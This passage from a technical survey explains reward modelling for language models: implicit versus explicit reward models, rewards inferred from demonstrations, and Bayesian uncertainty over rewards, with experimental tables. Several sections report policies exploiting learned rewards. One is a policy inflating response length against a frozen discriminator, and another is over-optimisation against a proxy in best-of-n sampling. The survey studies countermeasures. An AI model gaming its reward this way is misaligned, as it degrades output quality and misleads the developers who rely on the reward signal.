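Razin and colleagues disproved the reasoning behind one proposed explanation, that the task is harder to learn for an implicit reward model because it must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. The model does have to make correct answers more likely to give them a high reward, but they can remain very unlikely. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy finds the right answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still find it only about once in 45 million.

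One experiment compared implicit and explicit reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model picked the valid route over an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. However, the implicit model could not generate any valid routes itself.

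#### Sensitivity to wording

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. To show this, they worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. If only the scalar head is trained, the change for an explicit model is

η · (1 − σ(Δ)) · v(x′,y′) · (v(x,y_w) − v(x,y_l))

where η is the step size, Δ is the current reward gap and v is the last token's vector. The reward rises if the new response's vector is more aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. These vectors encode meaning, so the lesson can carry over to a response that shares no words with the training pair.

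Training an implicit reward model on one response changes its reward for a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. The probabilities of matching tokens in similar contexts rise or fall together. The probabilities of different tokens that could replace each other tend to move in opposite directions, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of its alternatives. Raising the reward of a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

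The difference is easiest to see with one-word responses. Suppose "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training pair, and the test pair is "Sure" and "Nope". An explicit model can rank "Sure" higher because its vector resembles that of "Yes". In the implicit model, training raises the weight of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the odds between "Sure" and "Nope" as they were in the reference policy, so the implicit reward gap between them stays at zero. Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed vectors and one-word responses, an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words remains at 50% however long training continues.

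An implicit reward model's accuracy can fall below 50% on longer responses. In a controlled experiment, researchers trained four small language models as both explicit and implicit reward models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In the training data, four fixed responses expressing agreement were preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

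#### Results on real preference data

Ordinary preference data are more varied, and the differences are smaller. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as both kinds of reward model. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
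| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on new wordings of familiar material. The largest difference was on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit models were barely better than guessing. But when trained on chat, the implicit models were about 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording does not explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues do not establish its cause.

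Tests of two other possible causes did not explain the implicit models' lower accuracy. An implicit reward uses vectors from the middle of the response, which do not reflect its full meaning, so one test trained explicit models on those vectors as well. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so the other test removed the reference policy from implicit models.

Explicit models also placed the rewards of two responses further apart, by an average of 1.01 standard deviations on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a policy's responses all get similar rewards.

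These results favour an explicit reward model for best-of-n sampling on prompts like those in the preference data, because the candidates are mostly new wordings of familiar answers. Developers who want to rank code with a model trained only on chat preferences would do better to test both an explicit reward model and the reward implied by a policy.

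## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Unlike every method so far, learning from demonstrations doesn't require anyone to judge responses. Many organisations already have demonstrations, such as past replies from experienced support staff. Developers normally use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to give each demonstrated response a higher probability. This produces a policy but no separate reward for ranking new responses. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the expert's responses.

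### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

A demonstration rules out very few rewards because it shows no bad responses. Suppose an expert answers the question about red wine with "Blot it, rinse in cold water, then wash with detergent". A reward that gives one point for mentioning cold water explains this answer, and so does one that gives a point for writing exactly ten words. Even a constant reward explains it, because an expert who finds all responses equally good loses nothing by giving this one.

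Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that experts give better responses more often, but not that they always give the best one. For language models, the usual assumption is that the expert's responses follow the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If π_E is the expert's distribution, we can solve for the reward just as in DPO:

r(x,y) = β · log(π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + C(x)

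A constant reward now fits only if the expert writes exactly like the reference policy.

For example, suppose experts answer a prompt with response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, while the reference policy gives each of them equally often. At β = 1, A's reward is ln 2 (0.69) above B's, and B's is ln 3 (1.10) above C's. At β = 2, both gaps double. If the reference policy already gave the three responses in the experts' proportions, all three rewards would be equal. The demonstrations therefore determine the reward only once developers have chosen β and the reference policy, and even then each prompt has an arbitrary offset. The formula also treats frequency as quality. If B is as good as A but fewer experts have heard of it, B still gets the lower reward. (Bayesian methods keep a distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one.)

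### Contrasting demonstrations with the policy's own samples

To fit the reward, we look for the one whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstration y_E under that policy is

log π_ref(y_E|x) + r(x,y_E)/β − log Z(x)

Its gradient, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive for models that reason before answering, is

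(1/β) · (∇r(x,y_E) − E[∇r(x,y′)])

where the average E is over responses y′ from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Each step raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the rewards of the policy's own samples. The second term comes from log Z(x). Without it, training could raise every reward forever.

In the example, all rewards start at zero and the policy gives each response a third of the time. At β = 1, the average push is +0.27 on A's reward, −0.03 on B's and −0.23 on C's. B's reward falls slightly, even though experts sometimes give B, because the policy gives it more often than they do. The pushes are zero when the policy's frequencies match the experts'.

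The method has to generate responses because nobody can compute an average over every possible text, and because the policy changes whenever the reward does. But it needs no new labels, since each response's source, either the dataset or the policy, serves as its label. The drawback is that training lowers a sample's reward even if the sample is better than the demonstration.

### Explicit and implicit algorithms

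*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats inferring a reward from demonstrations as a two-level problem. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward under the KL penalty, and the upper level adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more probable under that policy.

An example with three responses illustrates the two-level method's advantage over SFT. The responses are equally likely at first, and only one appears in the dataset. SFT moves all the probability to that response. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the two-level method gives it a probability of e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 79% for R = 1 and β = 0.5. The other two responses keep about 11% each, only because the reward is limited. If the reward can take any value, the two-level problem has the same solution as SFT, because both maximise the probability of the demonstrations.

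Their explicit algorithm trains a separate reward model and alternates between updating it and updating the policy. It takes about as long as two SFT runs plus the time to generate the samples. In the experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, one round was enough to improve on SFT.

The implicit algorithm computes the reward from the policy's log-ratios, as DPO does, so it needs only one trained model. Its gradient raises the log-probability of a demonstration and lowers that of a sample from the current policy. In this exact form, the contributions from the policy's own samples average to zero because its probabilities always sum to one, so only the SFT gradient remains. The practical version differs from SFT because it reuses samples from an earlier copy of the policy and applies a logistic loss to the difference in log-ratios. SPIN, an earlier method, is a special case that generates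 new samples less often.

Li and colleagues tested the implicit algorithm on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. The best setting raised the model's average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning from 59.48 to 61.03, while SPIN raised it to 61.02. Generating samples more often therefore made almost no difference.

A more direct test used only the preferred responses from a preference dataset as demonstrations. On held-out pairs, SFT gave the rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones, while both new algorithms did the opposite. The training data contained no rejected responses, so the models learned something about human preferences from the contrast between the demonstrations and the policy's own samples.

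#### Repeating the cycle

Some of the same researchers developed the explicit version further in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They pair each demonstration with a response from the current policy, label the demonstration as preferred and fit a reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They then train the policy on this reward, draw new responses and repeat. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Mistral 7B and trained on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues.

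| Reward | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN's implicit reward, second round | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Explicit reward, first round | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Explicit reward, second round | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The explicit reward was much more accurate than chance on chat and reasoning, but only about as accurate as chance on safety. One likely reason is that a dataset of helpful dialogues contains few refusals. The explicit reward's average was also well below the 84.7 of the standard reward model that Ye and colleagues trained on comparisons, starting from Llama 3 8B. SPIN's implicit reward scored below chance overall, which fits the earlier finding that implicit rewards can be inaccurate on new responses.

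The policy's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also rose from 5.37 to 6.60. In a separate experiment on summarising Reddit posts, a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote the demonstrations. A 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against that model rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. The larger model had been trained on human preferences, so its demonstrations already reflected human judgements.

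### Classifiers as rewards

Another way to get a reward is to train a classifier, or discriminator, to estimate the probability D(x,y) that a response is a demonstration and not a sample from the policy. With unlimited data and equal numbers of both, the best classifier satisfies

log(D/(1 − D)) = log(π_E(y|x)/π(y|x))

where π is the policy that supplied the samples. If this is the reference policy, the log-odds equal the maximum-entropy reward divided by β, apart from the offset for each prompt. In principle, then, a single round of classification recovers the reward.

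In practice, the classifier may learn who wrote a response and little about how good it is. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) used GPT-4's responses as demonstrations for much weaker models. A classifier could tell the two apart by the verbs GPT-4 uses most often or by its formatting. When such a classifier picks the best of n responses from the weaker model, it may choose one because it shares those features. A classifier trained on human demonstrations has the same problem, since it can separate human text from model text without assessing the quality of either.

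Sun and van der Schaar avoid this comparison. They first run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the SFT policy's outputs from those of the initial policy. Both policies are versions of the same model, so they share many habits of wording that no longer help the classifier, and it must rely on what SFT changed. However, SFT may also have copied some of the demonstrator's mannerisms, and the classifier can't learn anything from the demonstrations that the SFT policy didn't pick up.

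They tested the method with GPT-2 on harmlessness and with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness. In best-of-n sampling from the SFT policy, this classifier gave better results than classifiers trained on the demonstrations directly. GPT-4 compared the selected responses with ordinary ones from the SFT policy. On harmlessness, the classifier's choices won 68% of comparisons and lost 18%, while those of a reward model trained on human preferences won 49% and lost 25%. On helpfulness, the classifier's choices won 93% and the reward model's won 94%. The demonstration-based reward was about as useful as the preference-based one, although GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results.

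Ideally, this classifier's log-odds equal log(π_SFT/π_init), which developers can compute from the two policies without training a classifier. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar log-ratio to reward individual tokens. It proves that SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the finished policy already contains a reward for each token. That reward is unique only up to "shaping", which moves credit between the tokens of a response and changes the response's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

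One method rewards each token with its log-probability under the final SFT policy minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. After reinforcement learning on the same prompts, GPT-4o preferred the new policy's responses to those of the SFT policy in 57% to 67% of AlpacaEval comparisons, across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, each extra token lowers the total reward and the policy learns to write short responses. Win rates without the subtraction were between 45% and 51%.

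### PARED: a reward built from eight features

Restricting the classifier's inputs also limits which differences it can exploit. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) takes this approach in a method called PARED. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments. It answered each prompt once for adults and once for children, under different instructions, for a total of 4,000 demonstrations.

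PARED describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from Gemma 3 27B, the proportions of five topics that an algorithm finds in the text, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. Each audience has its own discriminator D, a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in total. The reward is log D. Developers can read the coefficients to see what the reward favours, but the reward can't reflect anything about the demonstrations that the eight features leave out.

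#### Good separation, modest ranking

The researchers first trained the discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B response. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to each prompt. The chosen response beat a randomly chosen one of the other 15 in 58.2% of comparisons, not counting ties. For adults the figure was 54.1%, within the margin of error of chance.

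The AUC measures how well a reward separates demonstrations from samples, but best-of-n sampling depends on how well the reward ranks samples against each other. Suppose every demonstration ends with a safety warning and no sample does. A discriminator that checks only for the warning has a perfect AUC of 1 but gives all 16 samples the same score. If it also gives a little weight to length, it will pick the longest sample, even if another is better. Wiliński and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's responses to a prompt were similar, which probably made useful selection even harder.

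Another check suggests that the discriminators partly detect which model wrote a response. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the demonstration instructions and the other with neutral ones, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original data with both audiences pooled.

#### Training a policy

For reinforcement learning, PARED refits the discriminators on recent samples as the policy changes. This requires no new demonstrations or preference labels, but Gemma 3 27B has to score every new response, so the reward does not come from the demonstrations alone. The table shows how often the trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B beat the original instruction-tuned model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and excluding ties.

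| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations preferred to samples | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of Gemma's two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Adding PARED after SFT raised the score by 6.8 points, but PARED was not a substitute for SFT. Without SFT, PARED did no better than training on Gemma's scores directly. After SFT, training on those scores made the policy worse while PARED improved it, so in that setting the discriminator had learned something useful from the demonstrations. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9%, PARED 64.6% and the two together 65.5%.

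The results were weaker for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy. SFT alone reached 50.1%, and adding PARED raised this to 61.8%, but training the SFT policy directly on the average of Gemma 3 27B's two scores reached 75.9%. For this model, that average was a better reward than the one inferred from demonstrations.

It is also unclear whether the Qwen policy improved by becoming more like the demonstrations. A measure of the distance between the two sets of features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training after SFT. The judge preferred the new responses even though, by this measure, they were less like GPT-5.1's.

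#### Freezing the discriminator

The researchers repeated the training with discriminators that stayed fixed after the initial fit. When training started from the SFT policy, the win rate dropped from 85.8% to 58.1%, well below that of SFT alone.

The coefficients help explain the failure. For adults, the weight on normalised length was +2.57, with another +2.75 on its square. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring interactions with other features, this growth adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the estimated odds that a response is a demonstration by more than ten. By the end, the AUC was 0.076, so a policy response outscored a held-out demonstration about 92% of the time. Developers can compute this AUC without new labels, and a value far below 0.5 is a clear warning that the policy is exploiting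 the reward.

With refitting, responses grew to only 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. Once long responses became typical of the policy, length no longer made a response look like a demonstration, and the next fit reduced the reward for length.

Leaving length out of the features worked about as well:

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
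| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With the length feature removed, refitting made little difference, and PARED no longer needed SFT to do well. The researchers evaluated the two feature sets in separate batches, so small differences between them mean little, but the rise from 72.1% to 84.6% is large. Refitting protects against shortcuts that developers have not foreseen, but removing a feature is simpler when they already know it is easy to exploit.

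### What the reward adds to SFT

Learning a reward from demonstrations uses the same examples as SFT and, if the reward function is unrestricted, has the same ideal policy. The reward can still help in practice because it scores the policy's own outputs, including its mistakes, while SFT trains only on the demonstrations. It also helps when the demonstrations contain only final answers but the policy needs to reason before answering. SFT on such data teaches the model to answer immediately. Maximising the probability of the answers while allowing for reasoning would require a sum over every possible chain of reasoning. A reward can score the answer alone, so reinforcement learning can find reasoning that leads to it without computing this sum.

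Cai and colleagues train a single model both to answer questions and to act as a critic that compares its answers with the expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) instead use a separate judge that estimates the probability that a single answer is a demonstration. Both methods keep training the critic or judge alongside the policy. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of these two methods, SFT, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

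| Task | Study | SFT | Learned reward | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, 7B model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Writing code that reaches a target number | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Working out a molecule's formula from its structure | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

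The learned reward is far better than SFT on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. On the chemistry task, SFT scores 13 points higher, probably because the model can learn to give the formula without reasoning. The comparison with the checking program slightly favours Bou and colleagues' method because they trained with the learned reward for longer.

The judge also has to be capable enough. On the coding task, training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge led to a score of 71.8, compared with 87.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Even a large judge becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers match the expert's, the best possible classifier gives every answer a probability of 50%, which is a constant reward again. A judge from the end of successful training may therefore be of little use for ranking other models' responses. Cai and colleagues found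 that a critic judging single answers does no better than chance at this stage and makes training unstable, so theirs compares two answers and can declare a tie. Without the pairwise comparison, accuracy on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 36.9%.

A reward for resembling demonstrations does not measure whether a response is true. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals, given only the title. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD tried to tell its abstracts from real ones and picked the wrong one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the model was trained. The trained model's abstracts often cite preliminary findings, as real ones do. Since the model had only the title to work from, it had to invent these findings, and the reward encouraged this because they made the abstracts look more real.

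When a program can check the answer, developers can combine that check with a reward learned from demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of the check, so only correct responses get a reward, and those that more closely resemble the human demonstrations get a larger one.

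## Bayesian reward models: a distribution over rewards instead of one score

The methods described so far all produce one reward function, although many others would fit the same comparisons or demonstrations about equally well. A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, so each response gets a standard deviation as well as a score. The standard deviation should be small for responses like those in the dataset and large for unfamiliar ones.

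### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The simplest case is a single pair of responses, A and B. Let z be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. A prior distribution describes which values of z are plausible before any votes are seen, and a uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed votes for a given z, which is z^a · (1 − z)^b for a votes for A and b votes for B. By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the distribution of z given the votes) is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With a uniform prior, it is the Beta distribution Beta(a + 1, b + 1), whose mean is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

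| Votes for A | Votes for B | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 29 points |
| 1 | 0 | 67% | 24 points |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 18 points |
| 300 | 100 | 75% | 2 points |

After 400 votes, z is almost certainly close to 75%, but nobody can tell how the next annotator will vote. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. About a quarter of annotators prefer B, and collecting more votes will not change that. The standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as votes accumulate. A model that outputs only a preference probability gives the same 67% after one vote as after four. (The spread of scores in Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model is also aleatoric.)

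For a whole reward model, the posterior is a distribution over the model's weights, θ. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision λ, where precision is one divided by the variance. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

Σ log σ(Δᵢ) − (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

where Δᵢ is the reward gap for pair i. The most probable weights are therefore the ones that ordinary Bradley-Terry training finds when it includes a penalty on large weights. This penalty also makes the best-fitting gap finite. Suppose the reward has a single weight, λ is 1 and the two responses differ by one unit of the feature. One comparison gives a gap of 0.40, and a thousand unanimous comparisons give 5.2.

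The most probable weights are only the peak of the posterior. Computing the full posterior exactly would require integrating over every possible setting of billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task. Each member starts from different random weights and trains on the data in a different order, and developers sometimes also give each one its own random resample of the preference pairs. The average of the members' scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. Training brings the members' scores closer together for responses similar to those in the dataset, but their scores for unfamiliar responses still depend on their starting weights.

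Training several full language models takes a lot of compute, so the members of an ensemble often share one. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared several methods and found none consistently best, describes two such designs. One puts several small networks on top of a frozen language model. The other trains several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's layers. In a review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues note that ensembles of adapters helped best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

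*RewardUQ* adds two penalties to each ensemble member's Bradley-Terry loss. One keeps the member's weights close to its own random starting point, so that the members stay different where the data do not constrain them. The other is the centring penalty described earlier, without which the members can learn different offsets for the same prompt. If three members score a response 1, 6 and −4, the standard deviation is 5, even if all three score it one point above the alternative.

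An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior. Each member is trained to fit the data well, whereas samples from the posterior would include weights that fit somewhat worse. The members also share a dataset and usually a pretrained model, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer, every member may give a very long response a high score, and the ensemble will then appear certain of that score.

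Monte Carlo dropout gets several scores from one model. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training. Developers normally switch it off afterwards, but for this method they leave it on, score each response several times with different selections, and take the mean and standard deviation of the scores. *RewardUQ* applies this method to the implicit reward of a DPO policy, using dropout just before the layer that outputs token probabilities.

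The standard deviation of a reward under dropout depends on how the reward is spread over the features. Suppose each feature drops out half the time and the remaining ones count double. A reward of 4 made up of four features worth 1 each has a standard deviation of 2, while a reward of 4 from a single feature has a standard deviation of 4. Training on more comparisons that contain these features changes the standard deviations only if it changes the weights.

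### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. It is easiest to derive when the language model is frozen and only the scalar head is uncertain. The reward is then θᵀz, where z is the last token's vector. For each pair, let d be the preferred response's vector minus the rejected one's, so that the reward gap is θᵀd. The negative logarithm of the posterior is

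J(θ) = −Σ log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Ordinary training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise J. The slope is zero there, so close to θ̂ we can approximate J by its value at the minimum plus

½ · (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating J twice gives

H = λI + Σ wᵢ · dᵢdᵢᵀ, where wᵢ = σ(Δᵢ) · (1 − σ(Δᵢ))

The posterior is proportional to exp(−J), so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The standard deviation of a response's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and that of a reward gap is √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

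The Hessian starts at the prior precision λ in every direction. Each comparison then adds precision, weighted by w, only along the direction in which its two responses differ. The weight is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts 50%. At a reward gap of 3 it is only 0.045, because a label adds little information when the outcome is nearly certain.

For example, suppose a response has two features, the prior precision is 1, and the dataset holds 100 comparisons. The two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in the first feature and are equal in the second. Annotators split evenly, so every weight is 0.25. The precision along the first feature is 1 + 100 · 0.25 = 26, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√26, or about 0.20. Along the second feature, the precision and standard deviation are both still 1, as they were before training.

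*RewardUQ* drops the weights and counts every comparison fully to save computation when new labels arrive. In this example, that would give a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.20. The method multiplies its standard deviations by an adjustable factor when it turns them into intervals. This factor can correct the overall scale but not the relative influence of easy and hard pairs.

The posterior covers only the rewards that the model can represent. For example, the earlier reward model that learned to give about one point per 100 words could have learned this from 100 comparisons between responses that differed by 100 words, of which the longer response won 73. With a prior precision of 1, the linear head would give a 2,000-word response a reward of 19 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Subtracting two standard deviations would still leave it with a score of about 10, while a 300-word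 response would score below 3. The standard deviation reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not the possibility that extra words stop helping after 400, because no setting of the weights can represent that.

### Laplace-LoRA reward models

A linear head on frozen features does not capture uncertainty about the features. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the Laplace approximation to the LoRA adapters. They train the reward model in the ordinary way, then compute a Gaussian centered on the trained adapter weights, so the mean score of every response stays the same. To get the variance of a score, they treat the reward as a linear function of the adapter weights near θ̂. The variance formula is then the same as for the linear head, with the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights in place of z.

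They then tested two ways of lowering the reward of uncertain responses. With s for the standard deviation, they are

r(x,y) − k · s and r(x,y) − k · s²

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The variance penalty is gentler when s is below 1 and harsher when it is above 1. Suppose that one response has a reward of 3 with s = 0.5, another has a reward of 5 with s = 2, and k = 1. Subtracting the standard deviation gives 2.5 and 3, so the uncertain response still wins. Subtracting the variance gives 2.75 and 1, so it loses.

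The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter gold model and the 70-million-parameter proxy described earlier. The proxy learned from pairs of responses generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers then drew 12,500 responses from the same policy for each of 1,000 new prompts and scored them with both models.

The same samples can be used to estimate the result of best-of-n sampling for any n up to 12,500. The researchers sort the responses to a prompt by proxy reward and calculate how often each one would rank highest among n chosen at random. With four responses and n = 2, the top one ranks highest in half of the possible pairs, the second in a third, the third in a sixth and the worst in none. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward. At n = 12,500, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats.

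With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell when n became very large. Both penalties gave considerably higher gold rewards at these large values of n. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, mostly at smaller n. An ensemble of ordinary proxies also did much better than a single one, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member helped further.

Yang and colleagues treat the ensemble members' errors as independent, so averaging five members with a variance of 1 each gives a variance of 0.2. This probably understates the uncertainty, since the members learned from the same comparisons and share some of their errors. The formula also leaves out how much the members' scores differ, which is the usual measure of an ensemble's uncertainty.

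The results show that the variances help identify which high scores to distrust, at least for a very small proxy. They give less guidance on using the method in practice, because the researchers compared several values of k by their gold rewards. Developers without a gold model would need another way to choose k.

### Variational inference

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a finished model, while variational inference makes it part of training. Researchers choose a convenient family of distributions, q, and adjust its parameters to minimise the KL divergence from q to the posterior. They cannot compute this divergence directly, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

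E_q[log p(data | r)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The two are equivalent because this quantity and the divergence always add up to the log-probability of the data, which does not depend on q. The quantity's first term favours rewards that explain the data, and its second term keeps q close to the prior.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) applies this approach to comparisons. Its model, BNRM, describes each response by how strongly each of a list of factors is present. The reward is a weighted sum of these strengths, with the same weights for all responses. The strengths and weights are random and cannot be negative. Randomness in the strengths is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and randomness in the weights is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The prior pushes most factors towards zero, so that the reward depends on only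 a few of them.

With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, BNRM scored 74.2 on held-out pairs, 83.6 on HHH-Alignment and 75.2 on MT-Bench. It scored 2 to 5 points higher on each test than GRM, the method that preserves the language model's features. BNRM's advantage over the standard loss grew when labels were scarce or noisy, and was as large as 16.7 points when 40% of the training labels were wrong. These gains may come as much from the small number of factors as from modelling uncertainty.

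BNRM relied less on length but still made errors related to style. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the standard loss. Yet BNRM's accuracy on these comparisons, inferred from its overall score, was only about 36%, compared with 33.6% for the standard loss.

Duan and colleagues also used a larger BNRM model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies. They report that the policies' average scores on eight standard tests rose by 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores in their results give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two-thirds of the larger gain comes from one trivia test. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the better policy's responses in 51% of their judgements and the original model's in 31%.

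### Variational inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, infers a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. Early methods sampled thousands of candidate rewards and had to find the best policy for each one. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this with AVRIL, which trains two networks jointly in a single run on a fixed dataset. One network outputs a Gaussian distribution over each action's reward, and the other outputs each action's Q-value, the total reward expected from that action and everything that follows it. The policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their Q-values.

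Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, adapted AVRIL to language models under the name AVA. The action is now the next token, so each token gets its own reward distribution. For the token at position t, training maximises

log π(y_t) − KL(q_t ‖ prior) + c · log q_t(Q_t − γ · Q_(t+1))

The first term is the log-probability of the token in the demonstration, which SFT also maximises. The second term keeps the token's reward distribution, q_t, close to the prior. The third term, weighted by c, makes the rewards consistent with the Q-values. Since Q_t is the total reward from this token onwards, the token's own reward should be Q_t minus the next token's Q-value, which γ can discount slightly. For example, if "cold" has a Q-value of 3.0, the next token, "water", has 2.6 and γ is 1, the implied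 reward for "cold" is 0.4. The third term is large when q_t gives the implied reward a high probability.

#### Do the distributions measure uncertainty?

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on simulated control tasks and on records of treatment decisions in intensive care, where it predicted doctors' decisions at least as accurately as other offline methods. In a small grid world, the standard deviation of the reward was, as it should be, largest in places the expert had rarely visited.

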